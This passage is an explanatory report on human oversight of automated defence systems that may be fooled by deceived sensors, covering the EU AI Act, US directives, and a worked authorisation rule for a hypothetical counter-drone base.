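The EU has gone furthest in writing human oversight of civilian systems into law. Its AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The systems it treats as "high-risk" include those that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water.

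The EU AI Act requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias. They do not have to approve each action, so an AI component could shut a gas valve by itself if a competent person was able to intervene.

Remote biometric identification is the exception, because nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, though mistaken matches in these fields can do some of the worst harm. The Act also doesn't require the two people to use different sources, so if both compare the same doctored image with the same photograph, they may well make the same mistake.

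The check would probably not have applied to an alert like the one at Kenwood High School, because gun-detection software identifies objects, not people. Two people reviewed that alert anyway.

The Act requires providers, where appropriate, to protect high-risk systems against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to make an AI model err. A sticker that changes how a camera's software reads a sign is clearly such an input. A false satellite position is a less clear case, because the model may process it correctly and still produce a wrong answer. A more general duty to withstand errors and faults in the system's surroundings may cover it, but regulators and courts will have to decide how far that duty extends.

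These duties do not apply to several of the automatic responses discussed earlier. The Act's introductory text indicates that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, which excludes most programs that block network traffic. A system that shuts down a plant according to a fixed pressure rule is not AI as the Act defines it. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws.

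The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Which rules mention deceived sensors

| Rule | Status | What people must do | Deceived sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force within the Pentagon | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Named; left to design and testing |
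| Senate committee's bill | Not law | Supervise, with means to intervene | Left to testing against adaptive adversaries |
| S. 4682 | Not law | Supervise and take manual control | Named; manual control is the remedy |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political commitment | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not addressed |
| Law of war | In force | Verify targets as far as feasible | Left to judgement |
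| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties begin in 2027 and 2028 | Oversee; two people confirm biometric matches | Hostile inputs to AI models named; other deception less clear |

The rules that mention deception place responsibility for it mainly on the people who build and test a system. An operator who suspects a fake threat can stop the system, but the rules contain no instructions on what evidence to look for or when to use that power.

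### What the deceiver may lawfully do

The law also applies to the side doing the deceiving. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful ruses of war. Russia's foam drones are therefore legal as decoys, though the attacks they accompany may be wrong for other reasons. But it is unlawful to kill or capture an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, so a warplane may not transmit an airliner's code to get close enough to fire.

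International radio regulations prohibit stations from sending false or misleading signals in peacetime. The ships and aircraft that lost track of their true positions around the Gulf and the Baltic show that governments at war, or close to it, have little to fear from this prohibition.

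## How to design an authorisation rule

Laws and directives leave most of the practical detail to whoever writes the procedure for a particular site. In December 2025, the US defense secretary signed guidance that required commanders of domestic military bases to write their own procedures against drones within 60 days. According to the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, commanders may judge a threat by the "totality of circumstances", and their authority no longer ends at the base's fence. That standard allows commanders to use local knowledge, but it does not specify what evidence a duty officer needs before shooting.

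Two shots in Texas in February 2026 show the difficulty of identifying a target. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), with the Pentagon's permission, used a laser on what it took for a Mexican cartel's drone. The object now appears to have been a party balloon, according to an unnamed official in NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). Later that month, the military used a laser on a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock. *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (Slayton, 2026) cites reports that the drone belonged to CBP itself. CBP had not told the Pentagon it would be flying there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*.

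People were using the laser both times, but they apparently lacked a closer look at the balloon and a list of the other agency's flights.

### A base with five possible responses

A hypothetical base has open fields to the north and a village to the south. It has a radar, a thermal camera, a receiver for drones' radio control signals, a jammer and 40 small interceptors. An attacking drone flies at 50 metres per second. The radar detects it 10 km away and needs 10 seconds to establish a track, and the base must destroy it at least 1 km away.

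An interceptor takes 15 seconds to launch and reach the 1 km point. The attacking drone covers 750 metres in that time, so the interceptor must launch by the time the drone is 1.75 km away. An officer who relied on the radar alone would have 155 seconds to decide. But the camera gives no clear picture until the drone is 4 km away, which leaves 45 seconds.

A rule for this base might look like this:

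| Action | Evidence needed | Who approves | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Any one sensor | Nobody | None | Tracking continues |
| Warn people to take cover | Radar track heading for the base | Nobody, but the duty officer can cancel | None | The siren sounds |
| Jam the control link | Radar track, and a control signal from the same direction | Duty officer | 10 seconds | The system jams for 30 seconds, up to three times |
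| Intercept over empty ground | Radar and camera agree; no known friendly or civilian flight there | Duty officer | Drone 1.75 km away | The system fires, up to six times |
| Intercept near people | The same, and air traffic control confirms that the flight is not one of its own | Duty officer and a second officer | Drone 1.75 km away | The system holds fire |

A refusal is always binding, so the last column applies only when nobody replies. Once the system has used up its automatic responses, each further response needs a person's approval until an officer resets the count.

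### Sorting by harm and reversibility

The rows are ordered by how much harm each response would do if the threat were false, and whether anyone could undo it. A siren takes up a few minutes of people's time. Jamming may disturb other radio users, but only until someone switches it off. Nobody can undo an interceptor's strike on a friendly aircraft, and debris falling on the village could kill people even if the target was hostile.

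EIN Presswire's *Joint Task Force test advances drone defenses* reports that the mobile kits the US military is assembling for its bases include autonomous tracking, radio countermeasures and an interceptor. A single permission to "counter drones" would apply the same rule to all three, so either the tracking would have to wait for an officer's approval or the interceptor could be launched without it.

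As with network alerts, sorting by how severe the threat looks would let the adversary choose the row.

### Stating the evidence

Each response needs its own list of required evidence, written beforehand in terms that somebody can check. Otherwise a tired crew can persuade itself to accept weaker evidence during an alarm. The list can be short if it fits the response. For example, a base might require a detected control signal before it jams a drone's control link. A drone flying a stored route may emit no such signal, so the base would not jam it, but jamming a link that the drone does not use would have no effect.

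A rule can also name evidence that forbids a response. The Texas incidents led the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to test the laser in New Mexico in March (Fortune, 2026). Evaluators flew aircraft behind simulated targets to demonstrate that the laser shuts down when it detects the position signal that commercial aircraft broadcast (DefenseScoop, 2026). The manufacturer, AeroVironment, says the laser also shuts off if its pre-fire checklist is not met (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon and FAA have successful counterdrone laser trial run*, 2026).

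This veto cannot protect an aircraft that is not broadcasting. The Straits Times' *Pentagon weighs using anti-drone lasers in Washington airspace* reported that the FAA considered advising pilots around El Paso to take care if their equipment was off. A hostile drone that broadcast like an airliner might also be able to switch the laser off. The veto would not have prevented the first mistake in Texas either, because a party balloon broadcasts nothing.

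### A source the same deception would not reach

The approving officer at the invented base has the camera and the list of flights, which help only if they provide evidence independent of the radar. The radar can still be used to aim the camera, because if the echo is false, the picture will show empty sky. But if software draws a box labelled "hostile drone" on the picture before the officer sees it, the officer is again partly checking the machine's classification. The screen should therefore show the unlabelled picture first.

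*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper by Gubrud and Altmann (2013) for the robotics experts' group ICRAC, sets a stricter standard. A commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment or on preprocessed data, and must otherwise hold fire. Taken literally, this would rule out approving a shot based on a radar symbol, because software has already processed everything on a radar screen. A thermal image would come much closer to meeting the standard.

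The accuracy of the list of flights depends on the agencies that supply it. Radar and camera could both have correctly detected CBP's drone when it flew near Fort Hancock. In November 2026 the US government announced a process for agencies to coordinate their use of counter-drone equipment, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). A base commander still needs something simpler, such as a phone line to someone who knows that night's flights.

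### When nobody answers

The approver may be busy, cut off or dead, so the rule has to specify what the system does if the approver doesn't respond. Otherwise, the programmer sets that policy by choosing a default.

Gubrud and Altmann propose a ban on autonomous weapons that could exempt systems protecting inhabited places or vehicles from incoming missiles and shells. An exempt system would still have to operate under human supervision and leave the decision to a person until "imperative safety reasons compel an automatic response", and it could never fire at people by itself.

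The row for empty ground applies this principle. The system waits until the drone is 1.75 km away, so the officer has the full 45 seconds to look at the camera picture. Waiting also gives the system time to correct itself, as the Patriot probably would have done with the Tornado.

Waiting until the drone is 1.75 km away gives the officer more time to decide but allows only one interception attempt. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, one attempt lets through one drone in five, while two successive attempts let through one in 25. If interceptors fly at 100 metres per second after 5 seconds of preparation, the first must leave when the drone is about 2.9 km away for a second attempt to be possible. The officer then has 22 seconds instead of 45. Gubrud and Altmann do not say whether safety "compels" a response at 2.9 km or at 1.75 km, so whoever writes the rule has to decide.

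Near people, the system holds fire if no human responds. This default is harder to defend than it looks, because holding fire can also get people killed. Newsweek reported an Associated Press count of more than 115 strikes, claimed by Iran or its allied militias, that had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with American equipment by the end of August 2026. A commander who expected a hit on a full barracks to kill more people than falling debris could reasonably choose the opposite default, and the model of the harm from waiting would support that choice if most alarms were real. An attacker who learns that the base holds fire over the village will also approach from that side. Moving some interceptors to where they can stop drones short of the village is better than changing the default.

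Stopping an automated response can also be unsafe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could do harm by stopping immediately while supporting a person or holding something hazardous. The same problem arises if the officer withdraws approval while an interceptor is in flight. Switching it off over the village would make it fall there, so by default it should fly on to an empty field.

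### Capping the automatic responses

If a single trick fools the sensors and nobody answers, the cap of six limits the loss to six of the base's 40 interceptors. The cap also means that in a real raid with nobody at the console, the seventh drone gets through.

Staffing is a sensible basis for the cap. If a replacement officer can reach the console within five minutes, the cap should cover the largest raid the base expects in that time.

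The count of automatic shots must not restart by itself. If six were allowed every hour, a patient attacker could make the base use up all its shots in under seven hours. The crew should also need more than a screen full of apparent threats to raise the cap. The commander could require outside confirmation, such as a report from another base that it can see the same raid.

### A second person for the gravest response

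Requiring two approvers also blocks some justified responses, so only the last row requires two. Suppose each officer approves the response in time for 90% of real threats, and approves it for 20% of fake ones. If they judge independently, both approve it for 81% of the real threats and 4% of the fake ones.

It is difficult to get two people to check independently of each other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews two aviation studies in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In experiments with a chemical plant, people checked the automation's decisions less often when they had a partner. In one of these experiments, the pair together checked no more decisions than one person did.

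Hospitals have the same problem when nurses check each other's preparation of a drug. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which over 90% of the required checks took place but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's work influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. The recommended remedy is for the second nurse to compare the dose with the original order before seeing the first nurse's check.

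The base can copy this by putting the second officer in another room. That officer looks at the camera picture and the flight list, and answers before learning what the duty officer decided. Both officers work during the same 45 seconds, because checking one after the other would halve the time for each.

Other extra staff may do more good by watching something else. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate uncrewed vehicles safely:

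people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Six interceptors with one payload each would need 13 people, which is unrealistic for a night watch. The division of labour behind the formula is easier to adopt, with one person watching the targets, another the surroundings and a third the equipment. Someone watching the equipment might have noticed that the Gettysburg's friend-or-foe system was down.

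The approval channel must itself be secure, since an adversary who can forge the officer's approval has no need to fool the officer.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

The discussion so far assumes that sensors either work or don't. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli considers sensors that fail and then seem to recover. He focuses on a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without new human input.

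One example is a munition that circles over an area its commander has approved. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys degrade the sensor picture, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the munition receives a clean position fix, or a target track steadies for a few seconds. If the rule for restoring permission simply reverses the rule for withdrawing it, full permission returns at once, and an enemy who controls the interference can choose when that happens.

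Oktenli's answer is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Engineers use a similar trick, called hysteresis, in thermostats. Heating that comes on below 19 degrees and goes off only above 21 does not switch constantly around 20. His proposal has four parts:

1. **Define the evidence for each kind of action.** The designers state what must be true before the system may navigate, track, recommend an attack or carry one out, and lawyers and commanders review this before anyone uses the weapon.
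2. **Separate withdrawal from recovery.** If a required condition fails, the permission goes immediately. It returns only after good evidence has lasted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has approved again, or some combination of these.
3. **Tie the permission to the evidence that earned it.** If the target track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the weapon acts, the old authorisation does not simply carry over.
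4. **Attack the recovery step in tests.** Testers plot the system's permissions during jamming and spoofing. They look for permission that returns too early, and check whether short bursts of interference can make the system switch back and forth.

He sets no universal recovery time, because a short-range defence under mass attack and a munition near civilians need different ones. He considers the scheme compatible with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but says testers lack a standard way to record permissions over time.

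On the Vincennes, a track number may have moved from one aircraft to another, and the third part would have helped with that kind of confusion. At the invented base, if an officer approves a shot at track 14 just before the software gives that number to something else, the approval should lapse. But if the rule were applied too strictly, it would cancel every approval at the radar's next sweep, so it has to state how far a track may change before someone must look again.

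Designers should decide beforehand what the weapon can still do with poor evidence, so that it loses only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It might keep tracking, move elsewhere, relay data or go home. It might even attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agreed, while other kinds needed confirmation from outside. One objection to withdrawing permissions is that the enemy will jam continuously and create a sanctuary where the weapon may never fire. Oktenli replies that leaving permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission", and that the enemy is already attacking the sensors.

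The reply works for a weapon that can wait, but a base under attack gains little from permission to keep tracking. The base would need a fallback that still stops drones, such as letting the officer approve shots over the fields from the camera alone while the radar is jammed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sensibly adds that a reduced mode needs its own explicit limits, because otherwise people treat it as normal operation with slightly worse performance.

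Slow recovery also makes short bursts of jamming more useful to the attacker in one respect. If a burst lasts *b* seconds and comes every *P* seconds, and recovery takes *R* seconds of clean readings, the system has its permission for

max(0, *P* − *b* − *R*) seconds in every *P*

Suppose an attacker interferes with the radar in 2-second bursts every 20 seconds. With instant recovery, the base may fire automatically for 18 of every 20 seconds, and the attacker decides when each of these periods starts. With a recovery time of 30 seconds, the base never regains permission to fire automatically while the bursts continue, even though the radar is clear 90% of the time. The attacker can no longer time a false shot, but can switch off automatic fire with only brief bursts.

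*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this an authority-denial attack. It recommends that a confirmed serious failure take effect at once, and that the rule state how much corroboration an ambiguous reading needs. The other solution is to require fresh approval from an officer, which is probably better at a staffed base. The bursts then prevent only the shots that the system would have fired by itself.

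### A faked swarm

Suppose an adversary makes 30 drones appear on the base's radar, all approaching over the fields.

The rule works if all 30 contacts are false echoes. The system tracks them and sounds the siren, but the jammer stays off because the receiver finds no control signals. No interceptor launches, even if the duty officer has fainted, because the camera shows empty sky. People lose some time in the shelters, and some would stop going if the adversary created false echoes every night.

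Suppose instead that there is one real drone among 29 false echoes. If the camera and the officer need 5 seconds for each track, they can check only nine of the 30 tracks in the 45 seconds. There is a 70% chance that they do not reach the real drone and it gets through. The requirement for a second sensor, which protected the interceptors in the previous example, helps the attacker in this one.

The base would do better to buy cameras than to relax the rule. If nobody answered, dropping the camera requirement would help little, because six automatic shots at random tracks would target the real drone only 20% of the time. An officer who broke the rule and fired at all 30 tracks would probably stop the drone, but would have only ten interceptors left for the next raid. Four cameras, each with somebody watching, could check 36 tracks in the same time.

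Foam decoys are a harder problem because the base has no sensor that can tell whether a drone is armed, so the table includes no test for it. Radar and camera both correctly detect 30 incoming drones. If the officer approves every shot, the base again has ten interceptors left. If nobody answers, the cap stops the system after six shots, which saves interceptors but lets through any armed drone among the remaining 24. Since the rule can't identify the decoys and can only limit how many interceptors are used on them, cheaper interceptors would help more than a better rule.

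If the same decoys come over the village, two officers have to agree on each shot, and they will probably agree on only a few in time. This keeps the villagers fairly safe from the base's own weapons but leaves the base exposed to whatever is flying among the decoys.

### Logs and drills

After an incident, investigators need to know what the officers saw. The log should contain the evidence on the screen, the time, the decision and what the equipment then did. The network defence that Huynh and colleagues built records the administrator's decision separately from the technical result, because an approved block can still fail. If the software crashes during a response and cannot establish afterwards whether the block took effect, it holds the case for a person instead of trying again. Similarly, a launcher that has lost contact with its interceptor should wait for a person before sending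 another.

Gubrud and Altmann describe a log that would be hard to falsify. The console saves what the operator saw and did just before the shot, including a video of their hands on the controls. A sealed recorder, whose design anyone may inspect, stores the time and a hash, which is a short code computed from the saved data. Changing even one bit of the data later would produce a different code. A second recorder on the weapon shows whether the command came before the shot. The operator and the commander would also need personal physical keys. They designed the log to let inspectors verify a treaty without seeing military secrets, but the saved data would also help establish whether somebody had deceived the crew. The log could prove that a person gave the command, but not that the person had thought about it.

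*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a proposal about AI agents, addresses that weakness by monitoring the reviewer. The system records how long each decision takes, how often the reviewer rejects a request and whether they open the evidence. The agent loses some of its freedom to act unattended if approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence and a quarter passes without a rejection. These signs mean less at an air defence console, where a good officer may have to decide in seconds and a quiet quarter may contain nothing to reject.

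Planted fakes give a clearer measure, and they may also keep the crew alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews an experiment in which people noticed more of the automation's failures when it failed more often. A crew that sees a convincing fake every few weeks has a reason to keep checking the camera.

Few parts of the rule have gone through even a friendly test:

| Element | Status |
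|---|---|
| Shut-off when an aircraft broadcasts its position | Tested on a range with real aircraft, 2026 |
| Expiring blocks, rollback and holds on a network | Tested in a laboratory with simulated alerts |
| Second approver | Tested in other fields; little benefit without independence |
| Planted fakes to keep crews alert | Indirect support from complacency experiments |
| Waiting until safety compels a response | Proposal, 2013 |
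| Tamper-evident log and physical keys | Proposal, 2013 |
| Slow recovery and permission tied to evidence | Proposal, 2026 |
| Monitoring the approver | Proposal for AI agents, 2026 |
| The base's caps and deadlines | Invented for the example |

Success in service does not fill these gaps. Military officials said in September 2026 that the border laser had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks, while drone activity there fell by 75%, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Those figures bear on deterrence but don't measure how well the crews tell threats from balloons. To measure that, someone would have to recover the wreckage of each target and count the objects that the crews left alone.

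A realistic drill can be mistaken for a real attack, as happened at NORAD in 1979. The crew being tested should not know that the swarm is fake, so its launch button must be disconnected, and a second crew with working controls must watch for a real swarm.
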